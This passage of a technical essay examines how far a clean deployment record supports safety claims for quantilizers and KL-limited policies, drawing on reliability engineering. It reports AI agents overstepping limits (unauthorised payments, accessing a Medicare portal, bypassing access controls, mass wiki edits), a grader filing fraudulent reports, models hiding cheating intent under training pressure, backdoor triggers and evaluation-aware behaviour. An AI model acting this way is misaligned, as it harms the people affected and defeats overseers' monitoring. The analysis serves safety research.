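For short chats, 300 million uses is a modest number. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* gives OpenAI's volume in July 2025 as 2.5 billion prompts a day, so 300 million prompts would take about three hours. The volume is probably higher now, since IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026. A less popular system would still reach 300 million fairly quickly. PYMNTS also cites 56 million monthly users for Anthropic's Claude, and if each sent only ten prompts a month, that would take about 16 days.

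These counts are generous, because they treat every prompt as a chance for the disaster to happen. A request for a birthday poem gives a model no opportunity to delete backups. If one prompt in 10,000 offers an opportunity for the harm, 2.5 billion prompts a day contain 250,000 relevant uses, and 300 million take more than three years. ChatGPT's traffic also covers more than one model, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. A developer should therefore count only uses that resemble the quantilizer's intended work.

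There seems to be no public count of long agent tasks, such as a day of programming. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had passed a billion users across ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its workplace product ChatGPT Work, but most of them may never have given an agent a long task. A developer whose model completed 100,000 long tasks a day would need a little over eight years to reach 300 million, and at a million a day it would need ten months. Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos 5.1 after about two months, and a model replaced that quickly would have to complete five million long tasks a day to build up the record.

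Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity incidents. If a search of that size had found no incidents and missed none, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about one in 47,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then fail up to 100 times as often, or once in 470 tasks. With a tenfold cap, the limit would be one in 4,700, which might be acceptable for a minor harm but hardly for a disaster.

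Short chats are therefore numerous enough to support strong statistical claims about the harms a chat can do. Such claims are needed most for the risks of long agent tasks, where the record is much smaller.

### What a KL budget allows

All of this assumes a ratio cap. A KL limit protects much less against rare disasters, as the earlier example of a one-nat limit showed. The exact worst case under a KL limit can be calculated with a formula.

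Let p be the reference policy's chance of disaster and x the new policy's. Many policies have the same x, and the one closest to the reference policy in KL divergence keeps the relative weights of all the disastrous actions, and of all the harmless ones, unchanged. It multiplies the disastrous actions by x/p and the harmless ones by (1 − x)/(1 − p). Its divergence is

x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

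No policy with disaster chance x can have a divergence smaller than this expression, so the worst case is the largest x that keeps the expression within the budget. With p = 10⁻⁹ and a budget of 10 nats, that x is about 0.52, where the first term is about 10.35 and the second about −0.35. The new policy can therefore cause the disaster more than half the time. A ratio cap of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, would limit that chance to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. The comparison is fair because a policy under that cap can never have a KL divergence above 10 nats.

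A longer record barely improves the worst case under a KL budget, because p enters the formula only through its logarithm:

| Reference policy's chance of disaster | Clean uses needed to support it | Worst case, ratio cap of e¹⁰ | Worst case, KL budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 in 45 | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 in 45,000 | 52% |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 1 in 45 million | 39% |

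In the worked example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the developer kept this as a KL budget but dropped the ratio cap, the same 300 million clean uses would allow a 28% chance of disaster instead of one in a million. No record could be long enough to restore the one-in-a-million limit, because the reference policy's own chance of disaster would have to be about 10 to the power of minus two million. The developer could instead shrink the KL budget, but with 300 million clean uses it would have to be less than four millionths of a nat, which leaves almost no room for optimization.

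This worst case assumes that the new policy spends its whole budget on the disaster, which would make sense only if the proxy scored the disaster far above everything else. In KL-regularized optimization with a fixed penalty weight, a bounded proxy rules this out. The best policy multiplies each action's probability by exp(r(a)/β)/Z, where Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). If scores lie between r_min and r_max, Z is at least exp(r_min/β), so

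π*(a)/π₀(a) ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β).

That formula is a ratio cap. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is e¹⁰, so the probability of the one-in-a-billion disaster stays below about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. The formula often overestimates how much an action's probability can rise. In the cloud-computing example, it gives a cap of e⁹, about 8,100, but the probability of deleting the backups rose by a factor of only fifteen. A developer can get a tighter cap by sampling from the reference policy to estimate Z.

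A second limit applies when the checker scores a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The best policy multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, and the total probability of passing can't exceed one. If the reference policy passes a fraction s of the time, the factor can't exceed 1/s, however small β is. The factor is therefore at most ten on a task that the reference policy solves in one attempt out of ten. On a task that it solves once in a million attempts, this limit is a million, so only a large enough β can keep the factor small.

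These caps hold for the exact solution, which training only approximates. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 squares the cap, from about 22,000 to about 485 million, so a developer who lowers β until the model scores well may lose the protection without noticing. If the proxy has no upper bound, there may be no cap at all, which allows the heavy-tailed failures described earlier.

### Selecting at every step

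An agent that selects among actions at every step of a long task needs a far longer record than one that selects among complete plans. Suppose an agent tidies a company's cloud storage in 20 steps. At each step, the reference policy is equally likely to make a cautious or an aggressive choice, and the aggressive one frees slightly more space. If all 20 choices are aggressive, the agent deletes the last copy of something important. Otherwise, nothing goes wrong. The reference policy causes this failure about once in a million tasks (1 in 2²⁰).

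A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that works step by step picks from the better half of the options at each step. It always makes the aggressive choice, so it deletes the last copy in every task. This doubles the probability of the aggressive choice at each of the 20 steps, which multiplies the probability of deletion by about a million. A quantilizer with the same q that ranks complete plans deletes the last copy about twice in a million tasks.

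To guarantee a one-in-a-million limit on failure in the worst case, the whole-plan quantilizer needs a reference policy that has completed six million tasks without failure, and the step-by-step quantilizer needs one that has completed more than three trillion.

The worst case requires a harm that builds up over many steps. If a single bad step is enough to cause the harm, and earlier steps don't make it more likely, the step-by-step quantilizer at most doubles the risk of each step, and so at most roughly doubles the risk of the whole task. A developer who knows that harms are of this kind can safely select at every step. But a developer may not know this in advance, and an agent's early choices usually affect the situations it faces later.

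Quantilal control extends the quantilizer to such cases. It represents a task as a set of states with known probabilities of moving between them, and assumes that hidden harm adds up over the states the agent visits. For each state, it takes the ratio of the new policy's visits to the reference policy's visits over the whole task, giving later visits less weight. The best policy balances a high proxy score against a low maximum ratio, and an algorithm can find it in a reasonable time when the number of states is manageable.

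The protection depends on what information the states include. If each state in the storage example includes the number of aggressive choices so far, the reference policy almost never reaches "20 out of 20", and a low ratio keeps that state rare. Without the count, the harm doesn't belong to any one state and the guarantee fails. A language-model agent's state is in effect its whole transcript so far. Limiting the ratio for every complete transcript amounts to a cap on the whole plan, so quantilal control offers little benefit there unless someone finds a shorter description of the state that still captures the harm.

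### What prior beliefs change

The rule of three uses only the record. Engineers usually know more than that about a system, and a Bayesian analysis can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as the record grows. But when failures are rare or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible rate.

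In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they are willing to assert, and the method gives the least favourable conclusion among all the priors consistent with those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to driverless cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that a car is at least this safe.

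In their version, the assessor asserts a probability θ that the car meets an engineering goal, here a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. The assessor also accepts that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. The worst prior then has only two rates, with all of θ exactly at the goal, ε, and the rest just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. This makes good and bad cars as hard to tell apart as the assessor's beliefs allow.

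Each clean mile shifts the odds slightly towards the good car, and after n miles the odds have grown by a factor of about exp((p − ε)n). For 95% confidence, they must reach 19 to 1, so the assessor needs

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 and only has to roughly double them. One who starts out 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171. The last column of the table applies the formula to the reference policy in the worked example, with a required rate of one in 100 million and a goal a hundred times stricter.

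| Method | Clean miles for a driverless car | Clean uses for the AI reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 275 million | 300 million |
| Prior confidence of 90% | 69 million | 75 million |
| Prior confidence of 50% | 273 million | 297 million |
| Prior confidence of 10% | 476 million | 519 million |

Strong prior confidence cuts the required record to a quarter, and weak confidence raises it by more than two thirds. An assessor who gives the goal even odds needs a record almost exactly as long as the rule of three requires. These changes are modest compared with the factor of a hundred that comes from q = 0.01.

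No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has asserted nothing about rates below that goal. This also sets a lower limit on q. If a developer's prior confidence is that the failure rate is at most one in ten million, and the quantilizer must cause disaster in at most one task in a million, then q can't go below 0.1, however long the record grows.

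The prior confidence also needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a car's safety could rest on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They don't expect anyone to verify the machine-learned driving software this way. The same approach could work for an AI agent if a separate permission check blocks the deletion of backups. It is much harder to see what could justify 90% confidence, before deployment, that a language model alone would cause a given disaster less than once in ten billion uses.

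A single failure greatly increases the mileage required. Under the 90% prior, a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes about 186 million clean miles by the formula above. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with one death in the record, it takes 3.88 billion. The worst prior now places the good cars at the physical limit of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, where even one death would be extraordinary, so the death is strong evidence that the car is one of the bad ones. The increase is smaller under the classical method, where one failure changes the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.7.

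*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method from failure rates to the probability that a system will get through its next m uses without failing. In one example, the target is a 99% chance that the next 46 uses are failure-free. An assessor whose prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free uses to reach it. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, the worst case consistent with those probabilities requires 46,861. The tenfold increase comes entirely from leaving open how the probability is spread within each range.

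One failure raises the two requirements to 9,229 and 52,320. For some choices of range, one failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many clean uses follow. In this example, that happens if the middle range extends above roughly 2.2 in 10,000, because the assessor can then never rule out a rate that is too high for the claim.

Predictions of this kind suit a quantilizer because its users want to know whether the next batch of tasks will go well. They also show how quickly selection reduces the assurance a clean record provides. With q = 0.01, one quantilized task can carry as much risk as 100 uses of the reference policy. A record of 46,861 clean uses, which supports 46 more ordinary uses, would leave roughly a 2% chance of failure in a single quantilized task.

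Aircraft certifiers face a similar shortage of evidence and respond by extending trust in stages. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, but perhaps only a thousand test flights before certification. A thousand flights can't show that the next 100 million will be safe, but certifiers need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, that record supports a larger fleet for the next six. A developer could expand the use of a quantilizer in the same way. The quantilizer's own failure-free uses would be better evidence than the reference policy's, because all of them involve the high-scoring actions that a quantilizer selects.

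Rushby and colleagues start from high confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. If it has none, it will never fail dangerously, however many flights it makes, so the chance of avoiding such failures in the future is at least the probability that the software has no such faults. Aviation standards provide some basis for this confidence by requiring dozens of checks on the software's requirements and code. A language model has no comparable specification to check against, so developers would have to rely more on its failure-free record and expand its use more slowly.

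### When uses are not independent

Every number so far assumes that uses are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if an assessor slightly doubts this. The two unknowns in their model are the overall failure rate and the probability of failure immediately after a failure. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is higher, failures and successes both cluster.

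In the extreme case, failures are perfectly correlated, so the system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of a clean record whether it takes ten tests or ten billion, so a long clean record is no better evidence of a low failure rate than a short one.

Salako and Zhao consider assessors who start out 60%, 63% and 83% confident that a system's failure rate is at most one in 10,000, the target for a safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Each also thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulate, their worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. An assessor who assumed the tests were independent would become almost certain that the system was safe.

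Confidence falls because even a good system should fail occasionally if its tests are independent and its failure rate is above zero. The more implausibly long the clean run becomes, the more likely it seems that the tests were not independent and that the system's failures come in clusters. This result depends on the assessor ruling out a failure rate of exactly zero. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that confidence falls much less if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults. Suspecting negative correlation has no noticeable effect.

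Testing is therefore worthwhile only if the assessor has enough prior confidence, as Salako and Zhao found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Without it, good results eventually lower the assessor's confidence. In some cases, a record with a few failures even gives more confidence than a clean one, presumably because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster.

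Failures in ordinary software can cluster because a series of similar inputs triggers the same fault, or because an initial failure corrupts the system's internal state and causes more. AI systems have the same problems. Each prompt in a conversation follows from the last. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so a new jailbreak or a change to a popular tool can affect all the copies at once. Passes can cluster too, because the tests were all too easy or because nobody noticed the failures.

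A rough correction is to count each group of uses that would fail together as one use. If prompts come in conversations of ten that succeed or fail as a whole, 300 million independent uses require three billion prompts, which is still little more than a day of ChatGPT's traffic. But if the disaster depends on some condition in the outside world that affects every user on the same day, a year of clean operation amounts to 365 trials, however many prompts it includes. The rule of three then limits the reference policy's failure rate to about 0.8%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could fail up to 82% of the time.

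## What can a clean deployment record fail to show?

A developer with a clean record has n uses in which nobody noticed anything going wrong, from one particular system in the hands of particular users. The rule of three treats these as n uses in which nothing went wrong. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. In their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater only weakens the support for it. A recorded failure can rebut the claim that a reference policy is safe. The possibility of unnoticed failures or changed conditions undercuts the claim, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove these doubts.

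### Failures that people miss or find late

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). On 26 June, for example, a model in testing made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and OpenAI did not find out until September.

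In another case, an OpenAI model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June and accessed non-public files, as *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports. According to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), OpenAI found the activity about two months later, in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. It emailed the government nearly four weeks after that, on 10 September.

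A developer may also leave a known failure out of its published record. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made over 15,000 edits. Outside researchers published the evidence. OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks but chose not to disclose it because it resembled others the company had already shared.

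Several of these cases arose in internal training or testing, so they don't count against the record of a released product. But they show how long a failure can stay hidden even from the company running the model. If failures can take three months to surface, a developer should count only uses that are at least three months old. Some models are replaced sooner than that, so a developer could judge their records only after replacing them.

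Automated graders are one reason for the delays. In another June case, a government website blocked an internal OpenAI model, which then found a way around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The grader did not consistently treat this as a problem, and marked some of the responses correct. In October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

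The effect on the statistics is easy to calculate if each failure has the same chance d of being noticed. A use then produces a noticed failure with probability dp, so after n uses without one, the rule of three gives

p ≤ 3/(dn).

If people and monitors notice half of all failures, 300 million clean uses provide only as much evidence as 150 million would if every failure were noticed. If they notice one in ten, the equivalent is 30 million. A quantilizer may also favour the failures that are hardest to notice. A plan whose harm the monitor misses may well get a high proxy score too, while an obviously bad plan scores too low to be selected. The quantilizer still multiplies the failure rate by at most 1/q, but this limit applies to the true rate, which includes failures missing from the record.

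A developer can estimate d by testing the monitor on known failures. AISI tested a monitor for cheating on examples that people had identified by hand, and still describes its counts as lower bounds. The estimate covers only the kinds of cheating that people already recognize. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find other kinds by having reasoning models search users' responses for signs of trouble. A user who complains about a missing file can reveal a failure that no monitor was designed to detect. This method won't work for a leaked password if the user never learns of the leak.

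OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should shorten the delays. Outsiders still depend on what companies find and choose to report. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

### Failures that supervision prevents

Companies that test driverless cars on public roads usually need a safety driver, who takes over if something goes wrong. Companies must report these takeovers, called disengagements, and the number tends to fall as the technology matures. Zhao and colleagues argue that this trend is useful for planning further tests but does not measure how safe the cars are.

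Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, because they distrust the car in unfamiliar traffic or find the ride uncomfortable. They also miss dangerous situations that end well by luck. The number of takeovers therefore depends on the driver as well as the car. As the car improves and rarely needs help, drivers have less reason to pay attention, so they may be slower to recognize the next failure. Fewer takeovers could mean a safer car, a less alert driver, or both.

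AI agents can run under similar supervision. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation if it finds a potential problem. The agent does not wait for this review before acting. OpenAI warns that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and recommends human approval for consequential actions.

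Suppose supervision lets through a fraction m of the harmful actions a model attempts. The bare model's rate of harm is then 1/m times the rate in the record. If m is 1%, a record showing that the supervised system causes harm in at most one in 100 million tasks shows only that the bare model would do so in at most one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that used the bare model as its reference could then cause harm in up to one in 10,000 tasks.

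The developer can avoid this loss by keeping the supervision in place. If m(a) is the chance that supervision lets action a through, the ratio cap gives

Σ Q(a) m(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) m(a) c(a).

The record measures the sum on the right, the expected harm from the supervised system. The supervised quantilizer causes at most 1/q times as much harm, provided that m(a) stays the same for every action. A filter with fixed weights and a fixed threshold meets this condition, but a human reviewer may not, for the reasons that apply to safety drivers. With q = 0.01, a reviewer who used to see one dangerous plan a week could see a hundred, among many other plans that look better than before, and might let a larger share of the dangerous ones through.

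Records of the interventions can help. Zhao and colleagues value near misses as a way to learn about a system that has not yet had an accident, and think better monitoring and log analysis might make the data usable for safety claims. A developer could count every stopped attempt as a failure of the bare model. This is cautious for the attempts the monitor stopped, but it also counts false alarms as failures.

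Separating false alarms from real failures requires knowing what would have happened without the intervention. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise from data logged before the intervention, and the result depends on the reconstruction model. For an AI agent, a developer could run the stopped command in an isolated copy of the computer system, if one exists.

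Tests without the usual safeguards measure the model itself more directly, but they cover far fewer situations than ordinary use. The UK test in which Mythos 5 affected real people was part of an exercise with seven models and 122 runs on two simulated corporate networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs.

### New users, tools and permissions

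A deployment record averages over the situations that happened to come up. Let w(s) be the share of past uses in situation s, w′(s) its share of future uses, and p(s) the model's failure rate in that situation. If no situation becomes more than k times as common, then

Σ w′(s) p(s) ≤ k · Σ w(s) p(s).

This is the quantilizer's inequality applied to situations instead of actions. Together, the two bounds allow a quantilizer under new conditions to fail up to k/q times as often as the reference policy did under the old ones.

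The factor k can easily be large. Suppose one past request in 10,000 involved customer backups. If the developer now sells the model as a storage assistant, and one request in ten involves them, k is 1,000. If a new tool creates a situation that never came up before, no finite k exists and the record sets no limit.

Conditions change even while a single model is in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. The median variation in misbehaviour rates was larger within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Part of this may be explained by changes in the instructions OpenAI gave its models, which are also changes in conditions.

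Prior knowledge about the new conditions can replace some of the missing experience. Zhao and colleagues work through an example in which a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. This is the distance an assessor with 90% prior confidence needed earlier. The company now wants to make the same safety claim in a second city.

| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further clean miles needed there |
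|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the car needs more than twice as many clean miles in the second city as it drove in the first. In the worst case, the remaining 20% is the probability that the car is almost perfect in the first city but too dangerous in the second. Clean driving in the first city is no evidence against this possibility. Beyond a certain point, more of it makes the possibility seem more likely, because an almost perfect car would be expected to have an extremely long clean record there.

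A record from the right conditions may still lack important detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows or stops a car's next manoeuvre. It can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. They restrict the data to narrow conditions, such as one software version at city junctions with traffic lights, in dry daylight and within one range of speeds. They then ask how much it matters if the log records failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers.

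Whether an assessor distinguishes between types of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but can then make an enormous difference. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that something failed. The less informed assessor is trying to be cautious but ends up too optimistic. Under weaker prior assumptions, the better-informed assessor can never regain 95% confidence. Those assumptions allow for the possibility that a good monitor virtually never makes that particular mistake, so a single instance is strong evidence that the monitor is bad.

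An AI agent's log has the same weakness if it records only that a task failed, without distinguishing a harmless crash from a deleted backup. A more detailed log would not remove another limit, since Salako and Muhammad say that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes of environment. An agent's environment can change in this way whenever someone gives it a new permission.

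### Replaying real conversations

Developers can study some of these problems by replaying past use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message and had another model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted the misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

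The aim was to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that the same graders later found in real use. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But in the main test, on GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many of those rates had barely changed.

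The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

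A developer could use the same method to examine a reference policy. Replay would show how the model responds to real requests without its filters, and newer graders might catch failures that people missed at the time. The developer could also give more weight to the kinds of request that the quantilizer will handle. But if those requests are rare in past use, the estimate will rest on few examples.

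Replay is much less useful for rare disasters. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or one conversation in 33,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise a failure rate just below that threshold to almost 0.3%. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the bias. OpenAI still considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks.

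Agents are also harder to replay than chats, because their commands affect other systems. Letting an untested model run those commands could cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results of the commands, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with the company's programming agent, Codex. The simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of network services. When it had these resources, an AI judge mistook its output for real results 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. Without them, the figure was 11.6%.

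This method needs records of how the tools behaved, so it is little help with a tool that nobody has used yet. Records also become less informative as they age. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. OpenAI notes that people's use of AI has changed since then, so old conversations may not trigger the same failures. But outsiders can use WildChat to check a developer's claims without access to private conversations, because it is public.

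### Behaviour that depends on being watched

A model might behave well because it thinks someone is testing it. OpenAI reports that this suspicion has already affected the results of some alignment tests, though a model that suspects a test may not act any differently.

Real use partly answers this worry because it looks much less like a test. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify the model's conversations and tasks as tests or real use. The copies labeled at least 98.9% of the material from every group of traditional tests as a test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on every measure.

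A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would have many chances to misbehave in real use, so a clean deployment record is better evidence than an equally long record of clean tests. It is weaker evidence if the model can tell when a monitor or a person is checking its work, since much real use is also supervised. The model's written reasoning may also omit a suspicion that affects its behaviour.

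Dangerous behaviour might also depend on a condition that has not yet occurred. Researchers have trained models to act normally until a particular phrase or date appears in the prompt. Until then, such a model's record can look the same as a harmless model's.

Models can also respond to circumstances in ways that nobody planned. In one set of AISI tests, no model sabotaged safety research unprompted. AISI then placed the models partway through an act of sabotage to see whether they would continue. Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. All four models would have the same clean record in a deployment where no such situation arose.

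A long clean record limits how often a harmful condition can have occurred. If the condition always causes a noticeable failure, then after 300 million independent clean uses it is unlikely to arise more than once in 100 million uses. But it may not stay that rare. If the trigger is a date, every user reaches it at once, and an attacker who discovers a trigger phrase can use it repeatedly. The quantilizer then offers little protection, because it caps harm only relative to the reference policy's harm in the same situation. If the reference policy causes harm half the time when the trigger is present, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may cause harm every time.

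Developers can look for such conditions by replaying conversations with details changed, such as the date or the signs that a monitor is present. But they can test only the changes they think of, and there are far too many combinations to cover. Real users expose the model to many more conditions, so a long and varied record is valuable, but it can't include conditions that don't exist yet.

### Training that hides failures

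Training can remove failures from the record without removing them from the model's behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, for example, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalized a model during training if its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide that intention and went on cheating. Anyone who judged it by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

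When a monitor's findings affect training, the training may remove only the failures the monitor can notice. If a model takes harmful shortcuts in 100 of every million tasks, a monitor notices 90 of them, and training eliminates only those 90, the record becomes clean while the model still takes a harmful shortcut once in 100,000 tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 built on this model could take one as often as once in 1,000 tasks. The chance d of noticing a failure has fallen from 90% to zero, so no amount of further use would reveal the problem.

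Training may even make the unnoticed failures more common. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues there is reason to believe OpenAI's agents received rewards for successful cheating. If a scoring program doesn't detect the cheating, it still gives the reward, and similar cheating becomes more likely.

Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. A developer can also keep one monitor out of training entirely and use only its findings for the deployment record. This protects that monitor from direct training pressure, but the monitor may still share blind spots with those used in training.

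Written reasoning may become less informative even without such a penalty. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Monitors can still examine what a model does. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their graders in the WildChat tests, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is encouraging for ordinary misbehaviour in chats, but it does not test deliberate concealment.

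### What a clean record can certify

A clean record can certify an upper limit on the rate of noticeable failures, for the system that produced the record, under conditions like those it has already met. A developer who wants to claim more has to adjust the limit. For a quantilizer, the adjusted limit is

3k / (d · m · q · n),

where k is the largest factor by which any situation becomes more common, d is the chance of noticing a failure, and m is the fraction of harmful attempts that the old supervision let through. If the same supervision stays in place and works equally well, m drops out of the formula.

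In the example with 300 million clean uses and q = 0.01, the limit was one disaster in a million tasks. If people notice only half of all failures and some situations become ten times as common, the limit rises to one in 50,000. If the developer also removes filters that stopped 99% of harmful attempts, it rises to one in 500. The clean record supplies only n, so the developer would need to test the monitor to estimate d, use a log of what the supervision stopped to estimate m, and compare past use with the work planned for the quantilizer to estimate k.

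## What changes if the reference is a learned copy of the trusted policy?

The reference policy is often a learned imitation of the trusted system, and the trusted system's deployment record does not cover the imitation. An SFT policy, for example, imitates the people who wrote its examples. In a July 2025 conference paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that staying close to such an imitation does not guarantee that a new policy will avoid actions the imitated people would never take. Even if those people would never delete a customer's backups, a new policy that stays close to the SFT policy might delete them.

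### Close to the copy, far from the original

Suppose a careful engineer never deletes backups, and a model trained on the engineer's work deletes them once in 1,000 tasks. Write τ for the trusted engineer, β for the copy and π for a new policy optimized from the copy. The copy is an excellent imitation by the usual measure, because the engineer's KL divergence from it is tiny:

D(τ‖β) = ln(1/0.999) ≈ 0.001 nats.

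Now let the new policy delete the backups in 10% of tasks and otherwise behave like the copy. It is also fairly close to the copy:

D(π‖β) = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.999) ≈ 0.37 nats.

But D(π‖τ) is infinite, because the new policy sometimes does what the engineer never does. Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two places each a mile from a third are at most two miles apart. The proof by Cohen and colleagues is shorter than this example because it lets the new policy equal the copy, so its divergence from the copy is zero but its divergence from the original is still infinite.

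D(π‖τ) is infinite only because the engineer's rate is exactly zero, but the problem remains even if that rate is slightly above zero. If the engineer deleted backups once in a billion tasks, D(π‖τ) would be about 1.75 nats, and the new policy would still delete them 100 million times as often as the engineer.

The cause is the direction in which training measures closeness. Training on examples penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something the demonstrator did, but penalizes it very little for giving a small probability to something the demonstrator would never do. Safety depends on the opposite direction, which averages over the new policy's actions. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that demonstrations let a developer estimate the divergence of the expert from the agent, but not of the agent from the expert. Estimating the latter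 requires the expert's probability for each of the agent's actions, which a list of examples doesn't include.

A ratio cap has the same weakness because it limits harm to a multiple of the copy's harm. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer using this copy as its reference could delete the backups in 10% of tasks, however careful the engineer was.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

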